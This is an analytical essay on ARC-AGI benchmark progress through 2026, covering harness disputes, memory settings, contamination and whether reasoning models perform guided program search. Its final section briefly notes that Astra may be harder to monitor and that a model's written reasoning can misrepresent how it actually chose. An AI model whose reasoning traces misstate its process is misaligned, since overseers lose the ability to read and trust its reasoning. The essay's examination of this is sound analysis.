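The models that followed Opus 4.6 did no better at first. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Opus 4.8 was the first model to score above 1%, in a run that cost more than $10,000. But ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the prompt had been reworded before that run to invite models to carry notes forward, so part of the small gain from 0.50% to 1.5% may come from the prompt.

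The large gains came in the summer. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.78% in early July, and two weeks later Opus 5 scored nearly four times as much. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that Opus 5 also finished five public games that no model had beaten. In September, GPT-6 Astra doubled the record on the standard harness and almost reached the maximum score on OpenAI's own harness.

The scores by harness for the last three models come from Faisal, except the 97.7% for Fable 5.2, which comes from ARC Prize's results page. That page does not label the harness, but it is presumably the provider's, since Fable 5.2 scored 81.2% on the standard one. Fable 5.2 leads on the standard harness, while GPT-6.2 Astra leads on the provider's.

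A high score on the grids of ARC-AGI-2 does not predict a high score on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2 and 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, a model from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% and 2.55%, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%.

### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra, using OpenAI's harness and maximum reasoning effort, used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize set that baseline by testing about 500 members of the public, whom it did not select for puzzle experience. ARC Prize had expected that even a model that could finish a game would need much more exploration than a person, so the number of moves would still separate people from machines.

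This result bears on Chollet's definition of intelligence because a player gains experience of a new game by making moves. Astra reached a high level of skill with less experience than a typical successful player. But Chollet's formula also divides by priors, and nobody has measured how much of each game's solution Astra already had from its training.

ARC-AGI-3's move count also leaves out thinking. Astra could think between moves for as long as its reasoning setting allowed. Its best run cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers less than $18 per game. The testers tried about nine games in a 90-minute session, without a notepad or code interpreter. The benchmark can therefore show that a model learns from few observations, but not that it learns cheaply.

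"Human level" is also higher than the average person's score. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates from ARC Prize's logs that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games, which are easier than the semi-private ones.

### What pretraining contributed

The results up to GPT-4.5 support Chollet's claim that larger pretraining runs alone would not solve ARC-AGI-1. According to the *ARC-AGI-3* paper, base models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026.

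Parameter count explains even less of the change. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and solved no tasks. Qwen3.8-27B has less than a sixth as many, and it matched the score of o3's most expensive run on ARC-AGI-1. The smaller model trained on far more text, with better methods and reinforcement learning.

But pretraining may still have mattered a great deal, because reinforcement learning starts from a pretrained model and can only strengthen what that model sometimes does. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* attributes the model's abilities to work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment. In Pachocki's data on OpenAI's base models, prediction began to improve much faster around February 2026, a few months before scores on the games began to rise sharply. This timing is consistent with pretraining having helped but doesn't establish it, because no company has published ARC scores for the same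 reinforcement learning applied to a weaker and a stronger base model.

### Reinforcement learning and thinking time

After the o3 result, ARC Prize published Chollet's verdict that "architecture is everything" and that no amount of extra compute would have got GPT-4 to the same score. The claim about compute is plausible, but "architecture" is misleading. DeepSeek turned V3 into R1 by changing the training, not the network design. OpenAI says little about how it built o3, but it has described the o-series as models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning.

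This kind of training and test-time compute work together, because the training teaches a model to make good use of a long chain of thought. The gain from giving a finished model more test-time compute is easier to measure. Besides the two o3 runs, one example is Poetiq's refinement loop, which raised Gemini 3 Pro's score on ARC-AGI-2 from 31% to 54% and its cost per task from $0.81 to $31. By July 2026 there was less left to gain, with Opus 5 scoring 88.3% on ARC-AGI-2 at high reasoning effort and 90.4% at maximum.

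ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort with both harnesses. Each cell gives the score and the cost of the whole run.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider's harness |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2%, $49,791 | 96.7%, $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6%, $48,090 | 98.4%, $19,285 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
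| Extra high | 59.3%, $37,317 | 98.4%, $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |

With the standard harness, Astra did much better at maximum effort than with none, although low effort gave the worst score of all. With the provider's harness, it came close to the maximum score at every effort setting. Runs with more thinking also tended to cost less, probably because they wasted fewer moves, and every move requires another call to the model. Even the cheapest run cost more than ARC Prize's $10,000 limit for its leaderboard.

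Changing the harness raised the score by 36 points at maximum effort and by more than 61 points with effort set to "none". If "none" means that the model wrote no hidden reasoning, the harness had little reasoning to preserve at that setting, so nearly all of that gain came from a better memory of the conversation.

### OpenAI's test of two settings

OpenAI, which had an interest in the result, ran the closest thing to a controlled experiment on memory. It was surprised that GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, because the model had helped solve open problems in mathematics and had finished a Pokémon game. OpenAI's researchers looked at the logs and found two features of the official harness that made it hard for the model to learn.

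1. After each move, the harness discarded the model's private reasoning. The model could see its earlier moves and some brief notes, but not the thinking behind them, so it had to work out the game anew every turn.
2. When the conversation grew past 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest messages. The model then also lost its earlier observations and moves.

In July 2026 OpenAI ran the same model on the 25 public games with its own software. It kept the reasoning between moves and replaced deletion with compaction, in which the model summarises a conversation that gets too long and continues from the summary. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got beyond the first.

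The model's weights and the games were the same in both runs, so this difference in score comes from the software. OpenAI did not report a score for each setting separately, so we can't tell whether keeping the reasoning or summarising it matters more. The new software also measured the 175,000 limit in tokens instead of characters, though OpenAI says the two are nearly the same here because most of the text consists of grids. The public games are easier than the semi-private ones. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones with the same harness, so the 38.3% would probably have been lower on the semi-private games.

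Memory accounts for a large part of Astra's final score, but the better model was also necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol got 38.3% on easy games with good memory. Two months later, Astra got 99.9% on harder games with the same kind of memory, and 62.7% without it.

### The dispute over harnesses

ARC Prize responded to OpenAI's test by saying that it uses one standardised setup, without any provider's special settings, so that comparisons between companies are fair. The Decoder reports that part of the dispute was whether ARC Prize had accessed OpenAI's models through an older interface that lacked useful features.

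ARC Prize's own tests gave it a stronger reason than fairness to be cautious about harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three public games, then tried the harnesses on the other public games, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of one game, Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. On another game, it scored 0% with and without the harness. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper concludes that such a harness contains its designers' knowledge of particular games, and that the score measures the designers' intelligence as much as the model's.

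OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain nothing about ARC, and ChatGPT normally runs with them. A person who forgot every thought after each move would also play badly, and nobody would treat the result as a measure of their ability to learn. But the standard harness lets a model save any notes it chooses, and deciding what to save is part of playing well. ARC Prize thinks a future AGI should manage with that, but it now publishes results for both setups.

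The dispute became public when OpenAI launched Astra. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the two models had used different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the scores on the same harness are 62.7% and 7.8%, and admits that TNW's own coverage had made the mistake. The correction is right, but the headline goes too far, because an eightfold improvement on the same harness in eight weeks has to come mostly from the model. The 99.9% is also the best of six runs, but the other five scored between 96.7% and 98.6%, so quoting the best one made little difference.

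TNW also reports that, with a harness from Nvidia, Claude Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2% to clearing every level. The 30.2% is a semi-private score, so the two results are not comparable if the second is for the public games. Still, the harness result suggests that Opus 5 could already do more than its official July score indicated.

ARC Prize foresaw some of this in its April 2026 paper, where it predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up inside the companies' products. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which outside researchers first tried on existing models and OpenAI later built into o1. By that standard, keeping a model's reasoning and summarising its history are now features of the system that customers buy.

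### Training on similar puzzles

In ARC Prize's report on the 2025 contest, Chollet and colleagues explained some of the gains on the grid puzzles by arguing that the performance of reasoning models still depends on what they know. On this view, a company can automate a kind of task if the base model has seen enough of the domain and the task has an exact check that can supply rewards.

ARC puzzles meet both conditions. A developer can have a model invent and solve ARC-style puzzles, check the solutions automatically and train the model on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, the model will have practised on puzzles that closely resemble almost any new one, even if it has never seen the private tasks. It then needs much less ability to adapt, which is what the puzzles were supposed to measure. This works only if the private tasks are similar to the public ones, as they are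 in ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2.

There is little evidence that companies have done this. While testing Gemini 3 Deep Think, ARC Prize noticed that the model called colour 3 green and colour 6 magenta in its reasoning. ARC uses those colours, but the prompt contained only numbers and did not mention ARC, so the model must have learned about ARC in training. That could have happened without any deliberate practice, because the puzzles have been public since 2019 and people have written a lot about them. ARC Prize said in December 2025 that it couldn't tell whether the overfitting was intentional, or exactly how much it helped.

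If o3 had mostly memorised public puzzles, it should have scored much higher on the public evaluation tasks than on the semi-private ones. With 6 attempts, it scored 82.8% on the public tasks and 75.7% on the semi-private ones. With 1,024 attempts, it scored 91.5% and 87.5%. ARC Prize considers gaps of this size, seven and four points, good agreement. This rough check makes memorisation of individual tasks an unlikely explanation, but it does not rule out practice on millions of similar tasks, which would raise both scores.

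ARC-AGI-3 is a better test because its designers published only 25 games and deliberately made the private ones unlike them. High scores on it are therefore evidence against the strongest form of the contamination argument, though they don't rule out that companies trained on invented games of the same general kind. ARC Prize tries to discount scores from systems that developers prepared specially for the test, but it cannot inspect anyone's training data. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, the ARC Prize team attributed the Opus 5 result to stronger logical reasoning, which let the model explore and plan more independently.

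Results on other tests leave the question open. TNW reports that Astra scored 61 on the research firm Artificial Analysis's general index, the same as the model it replaced, though it was ahead on some components and behind on others. A jump from 7.8% to 62.7% on one benchmark with no change in a broad index could mean that OpenAI trained for that benchmark, or that long games depend on a particular ability, such as keeping track of a plan, that the index hardly tests.

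### The predictions of October 2024

Chollet and Knoop argued for guided program search and expected someone to solve ARC-AGI with it within a few years. They also expected the solution to come from an outsider and use a small model.

They were right that it would take only a few years. The o3 preview passed 85% on ARC-AGI-1 two months later, sooner than they expected. But OpenAI is not an outsider, and o3 was neither small nor cheap.

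Large companies were also the first to reach high scores on ARC-AGI-2 and ARC-AGI-3. Outsiders reached them later, under much tighter limits. In December 2024 ARC Prize noted that a large ensemble of low-cost contest entries could reach 81% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1, although the prize-winning entry had scored only 53.5%. Two years later Yi-Chia Chen won what *Chen’s ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (EconoTimes, 2026) calls the first ARC-AGI Grand Prize. The prediction about an outsider came true if "crack" means meeting the contest's conditions, with open code and a few hours on modest hardware.

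Whether the prediction about size held depends on what counts as small. Frieder used a model that had 176 billion parameters before compression, about as many as GPT-3. Clearly small models have scored lower. Qwen3.8-27B scored 42.4% on ARC-AGI-2 in ARC Prize's test, and a model with 76 million parameters scored 35.69% on the contest leaderboard. Both scores would have beaten every entry in the 2025 contest, but neither is close to 85%.

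The hardest part of the prediction to judge is whether the method was guided program search. Frieder's agents fit the prediction well because they write programs, run them and revise them. Chollet also counted o3 as a form of guided program search, though it differed from what he had described. Checking that interpretation requires examining what reasoning models do before they answer.

ARC Prize's later forecasts proved too cautious. In December 2025 it expected ARC-AGI-3 to require new ideas. If new ideas contributed to the 2026 scores, the companies have not explained them. The known changes are better pretraining, more reinforcement learning and better memory.

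### What a full score proves, and the plan for ARC-AGI-4

A system that scores near 100% on ARC-AGI-3 can enter an unfamiliar game without instructions, work out its rules and goal, and win in about as few moves as a capable person. Chollet's 2024 claim that language models could not adapt to anything new no longer holds for the best systems.

Solving ARC-AGI-3 doesn't show that models can adapt to everything. ARC Prize said when it launched the benchmark that solving it would not be proof of AGI, and repeated this when GPT-6 Astra solved it. The games are small, their rules never change and involve no chance, and each has a definite goal. Marcus, a long-standing critic of relying on deep learning alone, found the result impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but he expected trouble with open-ended tasks in the real world, where it is harder to check whether an answer is right.

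A test of ordinary work gave a similar result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research group Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own staff's work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two models that lead its general index of AI capabilities. One of those two, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3.

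In December 2024, Chollet proposed a different sign of AGI, which is that people can no longer create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. By that criterion, how long each benchmark stays hard for AI matters more than the benchmark itself. After ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, it took five years for a model to exceed 85%. It took less than 15 months on ARC-AGI-2 and less than six on ARC-AGI-3. The tasks are also becoming more expensive to design, since the third version needed its own game studio.

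Faisal reports that the Foundation plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Its tasks will target what the organisers call the "invention gap" by requiring new ideas as well as known ones. The organisers say that AI can now work exhaustively through open problems once someone has stated them formally, and give the proof of the Riemann hypothesis as an example. They are also considering how to test whether AI can improve itself and innovate without a fixed goal.

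This may move the series away from its original rule. Most people can solve a grid puzzle, but few can produce a new idea on demand, so a test of invention could be hard for people too. The test will also need a way to score answers. If a computer can check them, developers can use the same check as a reward in training, as they can with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2. If not, ARC Prize will need human judges or another model to decide which ideas are new.

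## Whether reasoning models are themselves doing guided program search

Chollet counted the o3 preview as guided program search, and so claimed its success as support for his own argument. If o3 solves a puzzle by proposing rules and testing them until one fits, OpenAI reached 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1 by building roughly what he had asked for. But if o3 is the same kind of network as GPT-4o with more training, its score supports the case for scaling. OpenAI keeps o3's design and full chains of thought private, so outsiders have had to argue from token counts, prices, remarks by OpenAI's staff and, since 2026, recordings of newer models playing ARC-AGI-3.

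### Programs written in words

In Chollet's database picture of language models, GPT-4o only fetches and applies stored programs. In the report that ARC Prize published with o3's scores, he suggested that o3 could also combine stored pieces into a new program in its chain of thought. In the toy puzzle from the first section, such a program could be the sentence "cut out the shape, mirror it left to right and paint it colour 3". The network then carries out the sentence itself, whereas an ordinary program search would run the program as code.

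On this account, o3 searches through many possible chains of thought, perhaps with a tree search like AlphaZero's. The language model is the learned guide, and Chollet presumed that an evaluator, probably another model, judged the candidates. He thought a single task could take tens of millions of tokens because o3 had to explore so many paths. He said that outsiders could only speculate about how o3 worked.

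Chollet named two differences between o3 and his own proposal. He thought o3's programs were written in English, which a computer can't run, so a model had to judge them and might judge badly on unfamiliar tasks. He also believed that o3 depended on reasoning examples labelled by human experts, whereas AlphaZero learned to play by itself.

The point about human labels looked weaker less than six weeks later, when ARC Prize's *An Analysis of DeepSeek's R1-Zero and R1* (2025) compared R1 with R1-Zero, a version DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning without human-labelled reasoning. R1 scored 15.8% on ARC-AGI-1 and R1-Zero scored 14%. ARC Prize concluded that reinforcement learning can lead a model to develop its own DSL made of words, at least in fields like mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers.

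### One model, trained by reinforcement learning

OpenAI's staff described something simpler than Chollet did. A company representative told developers that o1 was a "model" and "not a system", according to Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI o1*. When OpenAI announced o3, its researcher Nat McAleese said the o-series models were still "just" large language models with reinforcement learning (RL) added, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o3 model shows major gains through reinforcement learning scaling*. The forum post *o3* quotes the explanation that o3 "is powered by further scaling up RL beyond o1". In *How far can reasoning models scale*, Epoch AI reads a chart from OpenAI's announcement as showing that the final o3 had ten times as much compute in reasoning training as o1.

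Nathan Lambert, who trains language models and writes the newsletter Interconnects, first thought that o1 searched while answering, but he argued the opposite in the newsletter's *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* (2024). He now thought that the exploration happens during training, when the model attempts many problems with checkable answers and training strengthens the reasoning that led to correct ones. When answering a question, in his view, the model writes one long chain of thought, and no other software branches it or scores its steps.

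Lambert replied to Chollet on the day o3's scores came out. In Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024), he called the references to Monte Carlo tree search "misguided" but understandable, and used the cost of the test to show why. At o1's price of $60 per million tokens, about $5,000 per puzzle would pay for some 80 million tokens, far more than one chain of thought could hold. But OpenAI had the model attempt each puzzle 1,024 times, or about 80,000 tokens per attempt. ARC Prize counted closer to 56,000. One chain can be that long, so the cost can be explained without a search tree, though a small tree is still possible because several short branches could also add up to 56,000 tokens.

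A third account, James Betker's blog post *Beating ARC the hard way* (2024), describes o3 brainstorming solutions and testing them in its own thoughts until one works. Betker, who worked at OpenAI at the time, also takes the result as a sign that reinforcement learning for reasoning continues to scale. If he is right, o3 searches for solutions, as Chollet argued, and it learned to do so through reinforcement learning, as Lambert argued.

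### How to tell a search from a better network

A single chain of text can contain a search. On the toy puzzle, a model might try *turn* in its reasoning, notice that pair 2 doesn't fit, and go back and try *mirror*. A depth-first search would try the same candidates in the same order. AlphaGo needed separate software to store its tree and choose the next position to examine, but a language model can do both jobs in its text, though less reliably. Looking for an explicit tree can therefore only show whether there is a separate search component, not whether the model is searching. Nobody has produced evidence of such a component in o3, and OpenAI's descriptions suggest it doesn't have one.

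Backtracking in the text is more informative, and it can emerge from training on final answers alone. Lambert reports that Tulu 3, an open model he worked on, began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times per answer when his team kept up this training for longer than was useful. But such a phrase can also be a habit of style, so it shows that the model is searching only if the check changes what the model does next.

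Drawing many complete answers is also a search, though a crude one, and its value depends on how the system chooses among the answers. Lambert believes that OpenAI took the most common answer, as the research firm SemiAnalysis had reported for o1 pro. Suppose a model gives the right grid in 5% of its attempts and two wrong grids in 20% and 10%. Among 1,024 attempts, about 51 would be right, yet voting would select the two wrong grids as the two guesses. A verifier that could recognise the right grid would almost certainly find it. o3 generated many answers but, as far as anyone outside OpenAI knows, had no check outside the network.

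A search should also do worse with less computation. In *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), ARC Prize noted that o1's accuracy on mathematics problems rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute, just as Greenblatt's accuracy had risen when he sampled more programs, and took this as the pattern of a search. Lambert replied in general terms that a developer could get such a curve without search by asking a model each question many times, grouping the answers by length and plotting how often each group was right.

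Better evidence comes from giving a model less time on the same puzzles. The table shows ARC-AGI-1 scores and the labels that ARC Prize gave each system in January 2025, which were guesses. ARC Prize used "search" to mean exploring several continuations at each step of a chain, and "sampling" to mean drawing many complete chains.

| System | Tokens per task | Score | ARC Prize's label |
|---|---|---|---|
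| o1, low effort | 7,000 | 20.5% | No search |
| o1, medium effort | 13,000 | 31% | No search |
| o1, high effort | 22,000 | 35% | No search |
| o3 preview, 6 attempts | 335,000 | 75.7% | Search and sampling |
| o3 preview, 1,024 attempts | 57 million | 87.5% | Search and sampling |

At high effort, o1 wrote about three times as many tokens as at low effort and scored 14.5 points more, or about 9 points per doubling of tokens. The o3 preview gained only 1.6 points each time OpenAI doubled the compute for extra attempts. The models differ, and o3 had less room to improve, but one would expect a gap of this size if a model can use its earlier mistakes later in the same chain, which it can't do across separate attempts. So o1, which ARC Prize labelled "no search", provides some of the better evidence that a single chain can do what a search does.

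By April 2025 ARC Prize had become more cautious. Its *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reported that the released o3 scored 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. Other models that write a single chain had levelled off at around 30%. ARC Prize suggested that o3 might use some improved form of sampling, but called this speculative without details of the design. OpenAI had told ARC Prize that the preview's level of test-time compute was not available in the product. The released model was also trained differently, so the fall from the preview's 75.7% doesn't show how the preview would have scored with less compute.

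ARC Prize also found that o3's wrong answers tended to be longer than its right ones. A search would produce this pattern, because it stops once a candidate passes and keeps going when none does. But a model that simply writes more about harder puzzles would produce it too.

Cutting the written reasoning matters less with newer models. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the semi-private games with its reasoning effort set to "none", as long as it could keep its conversation history. This is roughly what the earlier arithmetic predicts, since a guide that is nearly always right needs very little search. Astra may also be searching without writing anything down.

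### Guesses that nobody checked

ARC-AGI-3 made it possible to see where a model's reasoning goes wrong. ARC Prize reviewed 160 recordings of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 playing the public games. It wrote a correct strategy for each game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with that strategy, and then checked the findings by hand.

Most often, the models identified what an action did but didn't infer the rule behind it. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that one action rotated a container, and by step 6 it had observed another action apply paint. It never inferred that it had to rotate the container and then dip it to copy the target picture.

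The models also misidentified new games as familiar ones. GPT-5.5 identified ls20, a game about combinations of keys, as the arcade game Breakout. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* quotes its reasoning about nonexistent bricks, a paddle and a ball. The models associated other games with Tetris, Pong or Sokoban and used moves to test rules from those games.

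Success could also mislead them. In ka59, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions. It acted as if a click teleported its character, and the level was forgiving enough for this to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but Opus kept clicking on targets. The toy puzzle can mislead in the same way, since the program with *turn* passes pair 1.

ARC Prize described the difference between the models in terms of compression. Opus 4.7 quickly settled on a short theory of the game, which was often wrong. GPT-5.5 considered more ideas and had trouble settling on one. In ar25, it named the mirror effect that governs the game, then considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi.

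According to The Decoder, these errors will encourage critics who regard language models as pattern matchers. "Pattern matcher" is a fair description of a learned guide, and Chollet never expected more of one. In his scheme, a separate check catches the guide's bad guesses. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 made many guesses but seldom designed a move to test them, so the recordings from spring 2026 show learned guidance with very little search. The evidence for GPT-5.5 is indirect, because the model returned no reasoning in the official test, so ARC Prize ran it again in a special mode that prompted it to explain itself.

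### Astra's shorthand and its tools

Five months later, GPT-6 Astra's notes were very different. ARC Prize found that Astra had invented a compact notation for the notes it carried forward in the standard harness. In the game s5i5, it wrote `extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1` to plan changes to coloured mechanisms. Another line, `9−=(39,4), rotate=(49,18), 14+=(59,11)`, recorded which cell to click for each operation. In a different game, Astra noted the turn, its position, what it was carrying and which way it was facing.

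ARC Prize calls this a domain-specific language (DSL), but also describes it as an "on-the-fly algebraic shorthand" and not a full programming language. The plan resembles a short program in a DSL, with named operations and arguments in a particular order. But the notes contain only the plan Astra settled on, so they don't show how many others it considered, if any.

The evidence is clearer when Astra can run code. ARC Prize also tested it in the harness from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang et al., 2026), where it wrote new tools for each game, including programs that read the board, models of the game's state and search algorithms. In tu93, a maze with guards, it started with `maze_solver.py`, added combat rules in `combat_solver.py` and moving patrols in `patrol_solver.py`, and used `sync_state.py` to compare its predictions with what happened. Each set of tools resembles a small version of Chollet's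 growing library, but served only one game.

### Rules that a computer can run

PRO-LONG is a simple addition to a coding agent. The software records every board, action and result in a log, which can exceed 100,000 lines, and the agent searches the log with code. Fox and colleagues tested agents on the 25 public games, with at most 500 actions per game. The log raised scores by an average of 18 points over the same agent without it. Special tools for taking notes added little.

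In one example, Claude Fable 5 had written a simulator of s5i5. On the seventh level, it wrote a script that replayed every logged action through the simulator and compared the predicted boards with the real ones. It then corrected a rule it had got wrong. The log serves the same purpose as the example pairs in an ARC grid puzzle, and a computer can check whether the program fits it.

That removes the other difference Chollet saw between o3 and his proposal, because these programs are no longer English sentences that a model must judge. Other harnesses require this procedure. *Schema* (2026) has a model write each game's rules as a function that takes a board and an action and returns the next board. As Fox and colleagues describe it, the agent tests the function against past moves, then plans with a breadth-first search, which tries all plans of one move, then all plans of two, and so on.

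In four configurations of models and settings, *Schema* reports scores of 86.1% to 99.2% on the public games, compared with 1.2% to 20.2% in the basic harness. The basic harness offers no tools, so a fairer comparison is with the ordinary coding tools that Anthropic and OpenAI supply. With those tools, Fable 5 finished 14 of the 25 games and GPT-5.6 Sol finished 15 at maximum effort, and with *Schema* each finished all 25. According to Fox and colleagues, the published scores are the better of two runs.

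*Schema* also tested what happens without its check on revised rules. In one case, a revision improved the program's predictions for the current level but reduced the share of the game's history that the program reproduced from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check in place, the finished program reproduced 99.6%. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 had no such check when they carried a wrong theory from one level to the next.

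*Algebraic World Model* (2026) uses an even stricter verifier. Claude Opus 5 started each game with an empty book of concepts, which are rules that a computer can run and test against recorded moves. Over the 25 games it recorded 742 concepts and withdrew 143. The proof checker Lean then replayed the winning moves for all 183 levels. Opus 5 scored 99.9% with this method and 40.7% in the standard harness without code.

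Like Frieder's contest system, these are clearly guided program searches, but people built the loop around the model, which is different from finding a loop inside it. The strongest models may not need such a loop, at least on the public games. At maximum effort, GPT-5.6 Sol finished every public level with 41% fewer actions than the human baseline when it only had to keep its theory of the game as text. Requiring it to write and check a program raised its score slightly and worked at lower effort. The games had been public for months before that model came out, so results on hidden games would be better evidence.

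### Training as a search for programs

Some researchers at the leading laboratories, and others who study the internals of neural networks, suspect that training is itself a form of program search. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, whose ideal learner considers every program that could have produced the data and gives shorter ones more weight. No computer can do this in full, but the hypothesis is that gradient descent achieves something similar with a feasible amount of computation, through a process very different from trying programs one by one.

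Gradient descent can find well-structured programs, as the network that learned to add using trigonometry shows. Image recognition provides another example. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, a network that labels photographs, and found that its car detector combines detectors for wheels, windows and car bodies, which in turn depend on detectors for simpler shapes. The network uses the same edge detectors to recognise faces and buildings, as a programmer reuses subroutines, although nobody designed it that way. These cases don't show that gradient descent usually finds well-structured programs, or why it would.

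If the hypothesis is right, Chollet drew the line between curve-fitting and program search in the wrong place, and a larger training run is a larger program search. But that wouldn't settle his main complaint, because he wants a system that builds a new program when it meets a new task, and a model's weights normally stay fixed while it answers. A model could still assemble stored pieces in its chain of thought, or in the computation between one word and the next, so the hypothesis is compatible with either side's account of o3.

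Gary Marcus reads Astra's notes as support for his own programme. In *On Progress Toward AGI*, the Physics Forums user gleem quotes him as saying it was "extraordinarily vindicating" to see an OpenAI product create and manipulate symbolic models of the world, which he had promoted for nearly a decade. Marcus called his view very tentative, since OpenAI had disclosed little about how Astra works, and said the key question was how robust the ability is. The notes vindicate him only partly, because the symbols came out of training a neural network, and nothing OpenAI has published describes a symbolic component built in by hand. A supporter of scaling could cite the same notes as evidence that networks learn to use symbols when symbols help.

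### What the notes leave out

Astra scored 36 points higher at maximum effort with OpenAI's harness, which preserves its hidden reasoning as well as its visible notes. This shows that the notes are incomplete, though better handling of long conversations may explain part of the gain. ARC Prize can't read the hidden reasoning, which could be a record of rejected candidates or just a fuller description of the board. A record of rejected candidates would be strong evidence of search.

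Even complete notes would omit anything a model works out without writing it down. Another user in gleem's thread quotes Marcus as saying that Astra appears harder to monitor than earlier systems. If so, its written record is a poorer guide to how it works, and its text could show no backtracking even if it had considered several ideas.

Written reasoning can also mislead, because a model may write a tidy explanation of a choice it made in some other way. Code the agent has run is more reliable evidence. When Fable 5's script found a mismatch between the predicted boards and the real ones, the model changed its rule. Anyone can run the script again, or remove the check and see what happens, as *Schema* did. Researchers can't yet do the same with the reasoning of o3 or Astra, because OpenAI doesn't release it.
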